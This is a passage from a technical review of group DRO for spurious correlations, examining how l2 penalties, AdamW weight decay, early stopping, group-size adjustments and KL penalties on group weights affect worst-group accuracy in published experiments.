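Sagawa and colleagues also lowered the learning rate when they strengthened the penalty, from 0.001 to 0.00001 on Waterbirds and from 0.0001 to 0.00001 on CelebA. They explain that batch normalisation interacts with the l2 penalty, so they had to find a new learning rate for each penalty strength. They chose the highest rate that kept training stable.

The likely reason is how the penalty interacts with batch normalisation. Because batch normalisation rescales its inputs, halving all the weights that feed into a layer leaves the network's predictions unchanged but doubles the gradient with respect to those weights. A step twice as large on weights half as large has four times the relative effect. A strong penalty keeps shrinking the weights, so a learning rate that was stable at first can become too high.

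The linear examples are only a rough guide to how the penalty affects ResNet50. Small parameters restrict what a linear model can predict, but they don't have this effect in a layer followed by batch normalisation. The penalty therefore has to work through other parameters, such as those of the final layer, or by changing the size of the training steps.

A lower learning rate can also keep a network from fitting its data if training lasts for a limited number of epochs. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the penalty. However, the penalty's effect on each step did increase. With gradient g, learning rate η and penalty λ‖θ‖², one step of stochastic gradient descent is

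θ ← θ − η(g + 2λθ) = (1 − 2ηλ)θ − ηg

With an l2 penalty, each step shrinks the parameters by a fraction 2ηλ before adding the usual update. This fraction became 100 times larger on both datasets, even though the learning rates were lower.

The experiments also provide little evidence about intermediate penalties. In a larger comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues tried only three strengths per dataset: 0.0001, 0.1 and 1.0 for Waterbirds, and 0.0001, 0.01 and 0.1 for CelebA.

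### BERT and weight decay

Sagawa and colleagues tried seven l2 penalty strengths for BERT on MultiNLI (0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10), and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than without a penalty.

One possible reason is the optimiser. They trained BERT with AdamW, a variant of Adam, for which an l2 penalty and weight decay differ. Weight decay shrinks the parameters by a fixed fraction at each step. The formula above shows that an l2 penalty has exactly this effect in stochastic gradient descent.

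Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's recent size. If the l2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same measure. If two parameters are equal in size but their gradients are typically around 1 and 0.01, and the penalty's gradient is much smaller than either, the penalty shrinks the second parameter about 100 times as fast as the first. A comment in *Source code for trainer.optimization.adamw*, from the machine-learning library Towhee, gives this interaction as the reason not to add squared weights to the loss under Adam.

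AdamW instead applies the decay separately:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηu

where u is Adam's rescaled update. All parameters that receive the decay now shrink by the same fraction. But AdamW does not minimise the loss plus an l2 penalty, so neither the two-input formula nor the theorems of Zhai and colleagues apply to it directly.

The difference affects how closely a model fits its data. With an l2 penalty and ordinary gradient descent, the loss gradient weakens as the prediction approaches its target, until the penalty balances it and the prediction stops short. Adam's rescaling largely cancels this weakening. If a parameter's gradient keeps the same sign, the rescaled update u stays close to 1 in size, and the decay stops the parameter from growing only when it reaches about 1/λ. For λ = 0.1, this limit is 10, which may be far larger than fitting the data requires.

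Sagawa and colleagues call their BERT setting an l2 penalty, but a sample command in the *group DRO* code repository sets it through an option named "weight_decay". If the code passes this value to AdamW as decay, its effect depends on the length of training and the learning rate, which started at 0.00002 and fell linearly. Over the 20 epochs of the default runs, decay alone would shrink the parameters by about 1% at λ = 0.01, 12% at 0.1, 72% at 1 and almost 100% at 10.

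On this reading, the seven values ranged from negligible to destructive, so weak penalties alone do not explain the failure. Another explanation may be that shrinking BERT's parameters towards zero damages what it learned in pretraining. The penalty that Zhai and colleagues analysed avoids this by pulling the parameters towards their starting values. But such damage cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet50 also started from pretrained parameters and benefited from a penalty that pulled them towards zero.

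### A test on a 2026 language model

*STaR-DRO*, published in April 2026, tests regularisation in language models much larger than BERT. The models analyse messages between patients and clinicians. For each sentence, they have to identify passages and assign each passage one of nine codes, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and a more specific sub-code. The nine codes serve as the groups, which range in size from 26 to 930 annotations.

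The method, also called STaR-DRO, modifies group DRO by tracking a running average of each group's loss, so one unusual batch affects the weights less. It compares these averages with the mean for the groups in the current batch. Its update can reduce a group's weight to exactly zero, which group DRO's exponential update never does. It then converts the weights into loss multipliers. Groups with above-average weight get a multiplier greater than 1, up to a ceiling between 10 and 30, and all others get exactly 1. Dividing by the sum of the multipliers still lowers the easier groups' share of the total.

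On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning achieved an F1 score of 78.85 for the codes, compared with 76.74 for standard group DRO and 79.98 for STaR-DRO. F1 combines the share of predicted codes that are correct with the share of true codes that the model finds. Standard group DRO lowered the average group loss on validation data from 0.328 to 0.301 but did not produce better codes. On the 70-billion-parameter model, standard group DRO scored 80.02, slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning at 79.24, and STaR-DRO scored 81.47.

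The regularisation test compares weight decays of 0.01 and 0.1 for STaR-DRO on the 3-billion-parameter model. The stronger decay lowered the validation loss of all nine groups, by 0.016 to 0.068. Group losses ranged from about 0.22 to 0.34 with the weaker decay and from about 0.21 to 0.29 with the stronger one. On these rounded figures, the spread fell by a third, from 0.12 to 0.08, although the paper describes it as roughly halved.

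*STaR-DRO* interprets this as support for the 2019 finding, arguing that regularisation keeps the extra weight on hard groups from causing memorisation. But the test does not include ordinary fine-tuning at both levels of decay, which might have improved just as much, so it cannot show that regularisation is especially useful when combined with a robust objective.

The amount of decay is also surprisingly small. Fine-tuning used AdamW and LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. Three epochs over 1,268 training sentences in batches of three take about 1,270 steps. The learning rate peaks at 0.0002 and falls along a cosine curve. Over the whole run, decay alone would shrink the added matrices by about 0.1% at the weaker setting and 1.3% at the stronger one.

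It is hard to see how such a small difference could stop the model from memorising its training data. All nine groups improved, but their losses come from the same two fine-tuned models, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence. Repeating both runs with several random seeds would show whether the difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

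## What does early stopping change?

Early stopping can help group DRO because group weights affect how fast a network learns each group, even when they have little effect on the solution it would reach if training continued.

The two inputs of length 1 at right angles, both with target 1, show how this works. Suppose training minimises the weighted squared error without a penalty, starts from zero and takes very small steps. The prediction for an example with weight q then grows at a rate of q times its remaining error, so at time t it has reached

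1 − exp(−qt)

Here t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

| Time t | Predictions with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Predictions with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 and 0.18 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.00 and 0.63 | 0.99 and 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 and 1.00 |

As before, ERM gives the two groups weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and group DRO gives them equal weights. At t = 2, the smaller group's loss is 0.34 under ERM and 0.07 under group DRO. By t = 100, the two methods have produced the same model. The effect of the weights faded similarly in Byrd and Lipton's CIFAR-10 networks.

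Stopping early can also make ERM worse. In the example where a common input (1, 0) and a rare input (−1, 1) share a misleading background feature, the common input makes up 95% of the data. At t = 2, ERM predicts 0.78 for the common example and −0.64 for the rare one, so it has learned the background feature but not yet fitted the rare example. With equal weights, the predictions are 0.21 and 0.49, both with the right sign. With enough training, both predictions approach 1 under either weighting.

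### How stopping early resembles an l2 penalty

With an l2 penalty of strength μ, the prediction in the two-input example is q/(q + μ). *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares this formula with the early-stopping formula, 1 − exp(−qt), for linear regression in general, and matches the two by setting t = 1/μ. A penalty of 0.1 then corresponds to stopping at t = 10. The penalty gives predictions of 0.90 and 0.50 for the two inputs, and early stopping gives 1.00 and 0.63.

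They proved that, with this matching, the expected squared error of the early-stopped parameters is at most 1.69 times that of the penalised ones, at every stopping time and for any set of inputs. The bound applies to the error of the parameters as a whole, so it does not guarantee anything about the worst group.

Ali and colleagues also showed that stopping at time t gives exactly the same solution as a penalty whose strength differs between directions. In the two-input example, the equivalent penalty on an example with weight q is

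q / (exp(qt) − 1)

At t = 2, this is 0.18 for the example with weight 0.9 and 0.45 for the one with weight 0.1. Early stopping therefore most strongly restrains whatever has the least weight in the data, including details that occur in only one image.

This protection lasts longer for some groups than for others. Suppose again that every Waterbirds training image has a unique detail, and that the four groups have equal total weight. The unique detail of a waterbird on land could by itself bring the prediction to 0.36 at t = 100 and to 0.99 at t = 1,000. For a landbird on land, it could bring the prediction to only 0.07 at t = 1,000. With equal group weights, the network learns useful features in the smallest group faster, but it also memorises that group's images faster. Reweighted training therefore probably needs to be stopped sooner than ERM.

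Combining early stopping with an l2 penalty may add little. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) proves that early stopping has no benefit in least squares if the penalty is already large enough.

### The 2019 results

Sagawa and colleagues kept the default settings but trained ResNet50 for one epoch on each dataset, down from 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. With batches of 128 images, one epoch is about 38 updates on Waterbirds and 1,272 on CelebA. They trained BERT for three epochs instead of 20.

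| Dataset | Method | Average, training | Worst group, training | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 86.2% | 7.1% | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| | Group DRO | 80.1% | 74.2% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | ERM | 91.3% | 14.2% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| | Group DRO | 87.5% | 85.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 91.5% | 78.6% | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| | Group DRO | 86.1% | 83.3% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

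Compared with long training, early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group test accuracy by 9 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points below that of ERM stopped at the same time.

Early stopping lowers ERM's worst-group accuracy on the image datasets, which accounts for part of group DRO's lead there. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after one epoch, compared with 60.0% after the full 300. Its average accuracy after one epoch was 93.8%, close to the 95% or so that classifying by the background alone would give, so the network had probably learned little else in those 38 updates. Early-stopped group DRO beats fully trained ERM in worst-group accuracy by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

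On the image datasets, early stopping did about as well as the strong l2 penalty. The penalty gave 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, where the two methods' results differed by three photographs.

Early stopping worked on MultiNLI, although none of the seven l2 penalties had helped. A plausible reason is that a few epochs of fine-tuning leave BERT's parameters closer to their pretrained values, whereas the l2 penalty pulls them towards zero. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this explanation. Three epochs is the usual length for fine-tuning BERT, so the failure on MultiNLI appeared only because the default runs lasted much longer.

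The MultiNLI figures also complicate the account of why regularisation helps. Sagawa and colleagues argue that once regularisation has narrowed the generalisation gap, good test accuracy on the worst group depends on good training accuracy. But group DRO led ERM in worst-group accuracy by 4.7 points in training and 11.7 points at test, so more than half of its test lead came from a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

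### Test accuracy above training accuracy

After one epoch on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 86.0% at test but only 74.2% in training. Sagawa and colleagues do not explain this gap. Training accuracy was probably lower because they averaged it over the whole epoch, including the first updates, when the network had learned almost nothing, but measured test accuracy only at the end.

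The other results fit this inference. Test accuracy also exceeds training accuracy for ERM's average on Waterbirds and for every comparison on CelebA, so the cause is not specific to group DRO. If ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds were 50% for the first 7 of its 38 updates and 93.8% for the rest, its average over the epoch would be 85.7%, close to the reported 86.2%. On MultiNLI, where training lasted three epochs, training accuracy exceeds test accuracy, as usual.

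The two Waterbirds percentages may refer to different groups. An accuracy of 74.2% doesn't correspond to a whole number of images in either of the small groups, the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water. Either the figure counts repeated draws of the same images, or the worst group in training was one of the two large ones. These training accuracies are therefore a poor measure of how closely the stopped networks had fitted their data.

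### A toy problem in which timing matters

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues ran one version of a synthetic classification problem from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020). It shows what happens if training continues for too long. The labels are +1 and −1, and each input has three parts:

- a core feature that follows the label so closely that using it alone would misclassify about one example in 100 billion
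- a spurious feature that is four times as large and has a correlation of 0.8 with the label in training
- 1,200 noise features that are unrelated to the label but large enough to identify individual examples

In logistic regression experiments averaged over eight random seeds, models trained with empirical risk minimisation (ERM) used the spurious feature to classify the majority examples and the noise features to memorise the minority examples, so they did badly on new minority examples. Weighting the groups equally produced a classifier that relied on the core feature and did well on the worst group, but only with careful early stopping. The classifier's worst-group test accuracy declined as training continued.

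The group weights help at the start of training because they change the first gradient step. When all parameters are zero, the gradient for each feature is proportional to the feature's size times its correlation with the label. Under ERM, this product is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 for the spurious feature and 1 for the core feature, so the classifier learns the spurious feature faster. Equal group weights reduce the spurious feature's correlation with the label to zero, so the first step increases only the coefficients on the core feature and the noise.

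The later decline probably happens because this balance does not last. Minority examples have larger weights than majority examples, so the classifier memorises them sooner. Once their loss is low, they contribute little to the gradient. The majority examples then dominate the gradient, and in those the spurious feature still matches the label. Unlimited training leads to the max-margin classifier, which is the same with or without weights.

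Something similar seems to happen in large networks. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained group DRO with many combinations of settings and compared each run's best checkpoint (a copy of the network saved during training) with its last. The last checkpoints had poor worst-group accuracy in most runs, but retraining only the final layer on held-out data with equally sized groups greatly improved it. They suggest that networks may put more weight on spurious features late in training while keeping the information about core features in their earlier layers. If so, early stopping mainly protects the final layer.

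### How long is early?

The number of epochs is a poor guide to when training should stop, because its effect depends on the learning rate and the batch size. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, the best group DRO setting for CelebA stopped after about 15 epochs on average, compared with one epoch in 2019. But its learning rate was a tenth as high and its batches were half as large. As a result, t, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, was only three times as large, at about 0.39 compared with 0.13 for the 2019 run.

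The same paper confirms that reweighted methods reach their best result sooner. On Waterbirds, the best setting stopped after 3 epochs for importance weighting, 6 for group DRO and 257 for ERM. The two reweighted methods also used much stronger weight decay and a lower learning rate, so these numbers are not directly comparable. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only models with weak weight decay and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy over four datasets fell by an average of 10.3 points for group DRO and 9.4 points for ERM. Choosing the best epoch therefore helps ERM too, although stopping it after one epoch does not.

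They also suggest that stopping a reweighted method early resembles subsampling, because the network has seen only some of the majority examples by then. They estimate that their CelebA model had seen 44% of them after three epochs. However, if an epoch has as many draws as there are training images, split equally among the four groups, the model sees about 43% of the non-blond women after one epoch and 82% after three. The one-epoch runs of 2019 resemble subsampling more closely. With the same equal split, one epoch on Waterbirds covers 29% of the landbirds on land but uses each waterbird on land about 21 times.

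Small datasets can need many more epochs. Delzer and Bender found that group DRO converged slowly on training sets that mostly had 800 examples, whereas ordinary training usually converged well before 300 epochs.

When LaBonte and colleagues gave the smaller class more weight and trained on CelebA for about three times as long as usual, worst-group accuracy fell. Well-tuned early stopping also appeared to prevent this fall. But tuning the stopping point requires validation data with group labels, including enough examples from the smallest group.

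### Choosing the epoch from a few validation images

The usual procedure is to measure worst-group accuracy on validation data after each epoch and keep the best network. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. If a network's true accuracy on this group is 88%, the estimate has a sampling error of 2.8 points. The validation set is balanced by design; with the same proportions as the training data, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, and the sampling error would be 8.7 points.

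If two networks have true accuracies of 88% and 80% and their errors are independent, the worse one scores higher about 3% of the time on 133 validation images. On 14 images, it scores higher about 20% of the time and ties another 18%. Networks from neighbouring epochs tend to make the same mistakes, which makes comparisons between them more reliable. But comparing dozens of epochs gives a poor network more chances to come first by luck, and it biases the winner's validation accuracy upwards.

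*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses a stopping rule that allows for sampling error. Its method runs in several iterations and estimates worst-group accuracy from groups that the model itself has inferred. It stops when this estimate falls below the best value so far, p, by more than

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of validation examples in the worst group. The rule chooses between iterations of that method, not between epochs, but the same calculation could apply to epochs. For p = 0.88, the allowed drop is 5.5 points with 133 images and 17 points with 14. A rule this tolerant avoids stopping because of one bad estimate, but with 14 images it would also miss a substantial decline.

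Another option is to choose models by their average accuracy on the three worst groups instead of their accuracy on the single worst group. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image datasets with artificially added styles, this gave better results when there were many groups, except on a dataset of dogs. With four groups, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, it made no significant difference.

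The start of training can be unstable too. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes group DRO as highly sensitive to random initialisation and to noisy minority examples early in training, so its method keeps the group weights equal for the first few epochs before letting them change. This could conflict with early stopping if the best epoch comes very early. The 2019 image experiments lasted a single epoch, so such a warm-up would have turned group DRO into importance weighting.

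Early-stopped group DRO remains a standard baseline. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the strongest version of group DRO and quotes worst-group accuracies from Izmailov and colleagues of 90.7% on Waterbirds, 90.6% on CelebA and 73.5% on MultiNLI. The paper's main comparison lists 78.6%, 89.0% and 76.0% for group DRO, although it also selects checkpoints by worst-group accuracy. The 12-point difference on Waterbirds must therefore come largely from other settings or from variation between runs.

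## Can the objective correct for small groups overfitting more?

Sagawa and colleagues found that, even with a strong l2 penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group but only 1.0 points for the largest. Group DRO compares only training losses, so they added an estimate of each group's gap to its training loss.

### The group adjustment

Group i's generalisation gap is unknown during training, so Sagawa and colleagues estimate it as C/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the researcher tunes:

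minimise over θ: the maximum, over all groups i, of Lᵢ(θ) + C/√nᵢ

The square root comes from sampling theory. For a fixed model, the average loss over n random examples typically differs from the expected loss by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Training produces a model that depends on the examples, so a guarantee has to hold for every model that training might produce. *BARACK* (2022), which studies group robustness when only some examples have group labels, gives such a bound. With high probability, for all parameter vectors up to a given length, a group's training loss and true loss differ by at most a constant times √(p·log n / n), where p is the number of parameters.

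This bound is uninformative for ResNet50, which has over 20 million parameters, when the group has 56 images. The adjustment keeps only the bound's dependence on group size and replaces the rest with C.

| Waterbirds group | Training examples | Adjustment, C = 2 | Adjustment, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.062 | 0.123 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0.147 | 0.295 |
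| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0.267 | 0.535 |

Suppose C = 2 and every group has a training loss of 0.2. The adjusted losses then range from 0.234 to 0.467, and waterbirds on land, the smallest group, have the highest. Landbirds on land, the largest group, would have a higher adjusted loss only if their training loss were at least 0.23 above that of waterbirds on land. If the training losses stayed equal, the online algorithm with a step size of 0.1 would give the smallest group ten times the largest group's weight after 100 updates.

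The adjustment does not change the gradient of any group's loss, because it is a constant. It only changes how much weight each group receives. Under ERM those weights are fixed, so the adjustment would have no effect:

p₁(L₁ + C/√n₁) + … + pₘ(Lₘ + C/√nₘ) = average loss + a constant

### Why the adjustment still needs regularisation

If every training loss is near zero, the adjusted objective is about 0.267 for C = 2, regardless of the network's generalisation gaps. More networks minimise it than minimise the plain group DRO objective, because a network that fits the smallest group perfectly can have a loss of up to 0.23 on landbirds on land without raising the adjusted objective.

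The group weights also never settle here. The differences between the adjusted losses stay constant, so almost all the weight moves to the 56 images that the network has already fitted. Their gradients are tiny, so training nearly stops. The adjustment could still affect what the network learns before it fits the data, but it does not prevent that fit. Methods that require a larger margin for smaller groups can affect the final solution even when the network fits the data.

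### Results with a strong penalty

Sagawa and colleagues tried whole-number values of C from 0 to 5 with the strong l2 penalties and chose the value with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

| Dataset | Adjustment | Average, test | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| | C/√nᵢ | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| CelebA | None | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| | C/√nᵢ | 93.4% | 87.8% |

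On Waterbirds, the worst group's error rate fell from 15.4% to 9.5%. If waterbirds on land are the worst group in both cases, about 38 more of the group's 642 images were classified correctly, a gain roughly three times the sampling error of the difference. But average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that average, so the fall came from the larger groups.

The gain on CelebA is only two of 180 photographs and could easily be chance. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the l2 penalty, which worked better on CelebA and left less variation between the groups' gaps. The adjustment is also weaker there, because even the smallest group has 1,387 training images. At C = 5, the highest value they tried, the adjustments for CelebA's smallest and largest groups differ by only 0.12, half the difference on Waterbirds at C = 2. They did not test adjustments on MultiNLI,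 where stronger l2 penalties had not helped.

The best value for Waterbirds was C = 2, which gave the four groups similar validation accuracies. At C = 4 the adjustment overcorrected, and waterbirds on land did better at the expense of landbirds on land. This value lets the training loss on landbirds on land be 0.47 higher than on waterbirds on land before landbirds on land become the group with the highest adjusted loss. That is a large difference, since a network that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of only 0.69.

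The formula is only a rough guide to the real gaps. It implies that the smallest group's gap is about 8 times the largest group's, but the measured accuracy gaps differed by a factor of about 15. The formula refers to loss, not accuracy, so the two ratios need not match exactly. The real gaps also grow during training, while the adjustment stays constant. Sagawa and colleagues found that adjustments also help with early stopping, but they note that this is hard to study rigorously because the group losses are still changing when training stops.

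*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also uses group size, but differently. Its method shifts each example's internal features in the direction that raises the loss, by up to ε/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the size of the example's group, so the network has to classify examples from small groups correctly under larger shifts. Unlike adding a constant to each group's loss, this changes the loss's gradient. The method is meant to prepare the network for new kinds of example within a group. Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, tested it on a version of CelebA in which blond men wear glasses only in the test set. Worst-group accuracy was 59.2% for group DRO and 72.4% for this method.

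### Restraining the group weights

Another family of methods limits how far the group weights can move from equality. In the exact group DRO objective, the worst group gets all the weight, however small its lead over the others. A penalty on the weights can prevent this:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all q, of q₁L₁ + … + qₘLₘ − α·KL(q)

Here KL(q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group weights and equal weights:

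KL(q) = q₁ log(m·q₁) + … + qₘ log(m·qₘ)

The KL divergence of the group weights from uniform is zero when all weights are equal and log m when one of the m groups has all the weight. The weights that maximise the weighted loss minus α times this divergence are proportional to exp(Lᵢ/α), where Lᵢ is the loss of group i. For two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.2, the harder group gets over 99.9% of the weight at α = 0.1, 73% at α = 1 and 52% at α = 10.

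*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses this penalty to train a speech network on unlabelled recordings. The network receives recordings with some stretches masked and predicts a code for each masked moment. A randomly generated codebook determines the codes. The paper uses four codebooks and treats each as a group, so its groups are four prediction tasks on the same recordings, not four parts of the data.

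Without the penalty, the four losses at one training step lay between 3.29 and 3.35, yet the hardest codebook had a weight of 1. In a run with the penalty, the weights ranged from 0.23 to 0.28, which matches the formula for α = 1. Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on transcribed speech in five languages. The average word error rate was 9.1% without the penalty, 8.9% with fixed equal weights, 8.4% with α = 1, and 8.6% with α = 0.5 and α = 1.5. Group DRO without the penalty was slightly worse than equal weights, but the differences are small and appear to come from single runs.

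### A test on CT scans

*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) applies a KL penalty when training a network to classify chest CT scans as adenocarcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma (both lung cancers), COVID-19 or healthy. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, and the training set has 734 scans. Each combination of gender and diagnosis is a group. The smallest, women with squamous cell carcinoma, has only five training scans, compared with 125 for women with adenocarcinoma.

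The overall F1 score in the table averages over diagnoses and then over men and women. Focal loss, a standard method, gives more weight to examples the network predicts poorly.

| Method | Overall F1 | F1 for women with squamous cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.765 | 0.250 |
| Focal loss | 0.777 | 0.462 |
| Group DRO, α = 0 | 0.804 | 0.526 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.333 |
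| Group DRO, α = 0.3 | 0.787 | 0.375 |
| Group DRO, α = 0.5 | 0.815 | 0.636 |
| Group DRO, α = 1 | 0.787 | 0.316 |

Johnny and colleagues conclude that α = 0.5 balances protection of the worst group against average performance. But plain group DRO was only 0.011 behind, and smaller penalties did worse than no penalty. On a second task, detecting COVID-19 in scans from four hospitals, the scores were 0.817 at α = 0, 0.726 at α = 0.3 and 0.835 at α = 0.5. Johnny and colleagues attribute the drop at 0.3 to the penalty constraining the weights too much, but α = 0.5 constrains them more and so should have scored even lower.

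The scores for the smallest group depend on very few scans. *Advancing Lung Disease Diagnosis in 3D CT Scans* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 validation scans of women with squamous cell carcinoma in the same dataset. The rise from 0.526 to 0.636 could come from the network recognising seven of them instead of five. Johnny and colleagues also used the validation data to decide when to stop training, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

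A more serious problem is that α has no effect in the published formulas. The update for the group weights does not contain α. The KL term appears only in the network's training loss, and its gradient with respect to the network's parameters is zero because it depends only on the group weights. If the code follows these formulas, the differences between the five group DRO rows are random variation between runs. The algorithm of Khan and colleagues, by contrast, changes each weight in proportion to Lᵢ − α(1 + log(m·qᵢ)), which pulls large weights back down.

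The update also counts a group's loss as zero whenever a batch of eight scans contains no example of it. With random batches, about 5 of the 92 batches in an epoch would contain a scan of a woman with squamous cell carcinoma, and about 71 would contain one of a woman with adenocarcinoma. The rarer group's loss would have to be about 14 times as high for its weight to grow as fast. Sagawa and colleagues' online algorithm avoids this by sampling every group equally often.

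### How this differs from an l2 penalty

A KL penalty limits how unequal the group weights can become, whereas an l2 penalty limits how closely the network can fit its data. Once a network fits every training example, the KL formula gives all groups equal weight, so a KL penalty alone cannot solve the problem that Sagawa and colleagues found. That problem did not arise in the speech experiment, where the training losses stayed above 3.

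Equal group weights amount to importance weighting, not ERM, although Johnny and colleagues describe a large α as recovering ERM. With equal weights, each scan of a woman with squamous cell carcinoma counts 25 times as much as one of a woman with adenocarcinoma.

The two penalties can work together, as they do in the objective in *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025), where the KL term is meant to stop the group weights from collapsing onto one group. *STaR-DRO* likewise describes reweighting and weight decay as complementary. Johnny and colleagues used weight decay of only 0.0001, so early stopping was probably their main protection against memorisation.

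### Choosing the penalties on validation data

With two penalties, a researcher has two strengths to choose. Shen and colleagues analysed what happens when the choice minimises the worst-group loss on validation data. For given strengths λ and α, their model has the parameters W that solve

minimise over W: the maximum, over all q, of q₁L₁(W) + … + qₘLₘ(W) − (α/2)·‖q − u‖² + (λ/2)·‖W‖²

where u is the list of equal weights, so the penalty on q is a squared distance instead of a KL divergence. They call the method bilevel because one optimisation, over the strengths, contains another, over W.

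They proved that, with high probability, the chosen model's true worst-group loss exceeds that of any fixed comparison model W* by at most the sum of three parts:

- sampling errors proportional to 1/√n_min for the training set and for the validation set, where n_min is the size of the smallest group in each
- the lowest value, over all allowed strengths, of a bias (λ/2)·‖W*‖² + α/2 plus a term for overfitting
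- a cost for tuning, also proportional to 1/√n_min for the validation set

The overfitting term depends on how much one training example can change the model. Shen and colleagues bound the resulting change in loss by

β = (2G²/(λ·n_min))·(1 + B√m/α)

where G bounds the loss's gradient and B the loss itself. Replacing one of 56 images can change its group's average loss 62 times as much as replacing one of 3,498. Since any group might have most of the weight, the guarantee has to allow for the smallest one. The same applies to validation, because an accurate estimate of the largest loss requires accurate estimates for every group.

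In the formula, a larger λ limits how far W can move when one example changes, and a larger α stops the group weights from jumping between groups with similar losses, but both increase the bias. Balancing β against the l2 part of the bias gives a best λ proportional to 1/√n_min, so the penalty must be stronger when the rarest group is smaller. This agrees with the 2019 experiments, where Waterbirds needed a larger λ than CelebA.

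For datasets of this size, however, the guarantee is too loose to be informative. No loss can exceed B, but on Waterbirds, where the smallest groups have 56 training and 133 validation images, the sampling errors alone add up to 1.04B at 95% confidence. The tuning term is at least 4.9B, and it falls below B only if the smallest validation group has more than about 3,200 examples. CelebA's smallest has 182, according to *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for generating images of rare groups. The full bound also has a term proportional to √n/(λ·n_min), where n is the size of the whole training set, so collecting more majority examples without more minority ones loosens the bound.

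The theorem requires a convex loss and values of λ and α bounded away from zero, which excludes plain group DRO and unpenalised networks. Shen and colleagues apply it to a network's final layer. They extend it to the earlier layers by treating the parameters of those layers as extra settings to tune, but the theorem's tuning term then grows with the square root of the number of those parameters.

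In the experiments, the validation data train those earlier layers directly. On the CelebA version with glasses, choosing α this way, without shifting any features, gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.0%, compared with 59.2% for group DRO. Some of that gain may come from training on the validation images rather than from better tuning. The theorem does not predict this result because it assumes that each group looks the same in training and at test time.

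## Can the failure be fixed without strong regularisation?

The failure can be only partly fixed without strong regularisation. Changing the loss can make group sizes matter even in a network that fits every training example, but the best result from this approach on Waterbirds is about 5 points below group DRO with a strong l2 penalty. Discarding most of the majority examples and retraining only the last layer on balanced data are two other remedies that come closer to the regularised results or exceed them.

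### A loss with a heavier tail

Let z stand for y(θ·x), which grows as training continues. Wang and colleagues conclude that weights lose their effect because of the exponential tail of cross-entropy, and not because of overparameterisation as such. They replace the tail with one that shrinks more slowly:

ℓ(z) = 1 / (z − β + 1)^α for z ≥ β

Below β, the loss can be any decreasing convex function that joins the tail smoothly. With α = β = 1, the loss is 0.1 at z = 10, whereas cross-entropy is 0.00005. For an example with a weight of 256 to have the same weighted loss as an unweighted one, its z must be 256 times as large. This ratio stays the same as the parameters grow.

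For linearly separable data, they proved that gradient descent on this loss converges to the direction that solves

minimise over θ of length 1: w₁/z₁^α + … + wₙ/zₙ^α, with every zᵢ positive

With the polynomial loss, the limit depends on the weights, unlike the max-margin solution. The earlier dataset has a negative example at −1 and a positive example at +1, and the positive example has a weight of 256. The boundary settles at −0.73 with the polynomial loss and α = 1, but drifts back to 0 with an exponential loss.

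The usual weight is the imbalance ratio τ, the number of majority examples for each minority example. The theory of Wang and colleagues instead requires a weight close to τ³. When there are many more features than examples, the examples are nearly at right angles to one another. If they are exactly at right angles, minimising the sum above for α = 1 makes each zᵢ proportional to the cube root of its weight. The parameters are then a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient proportional to the same cube root.

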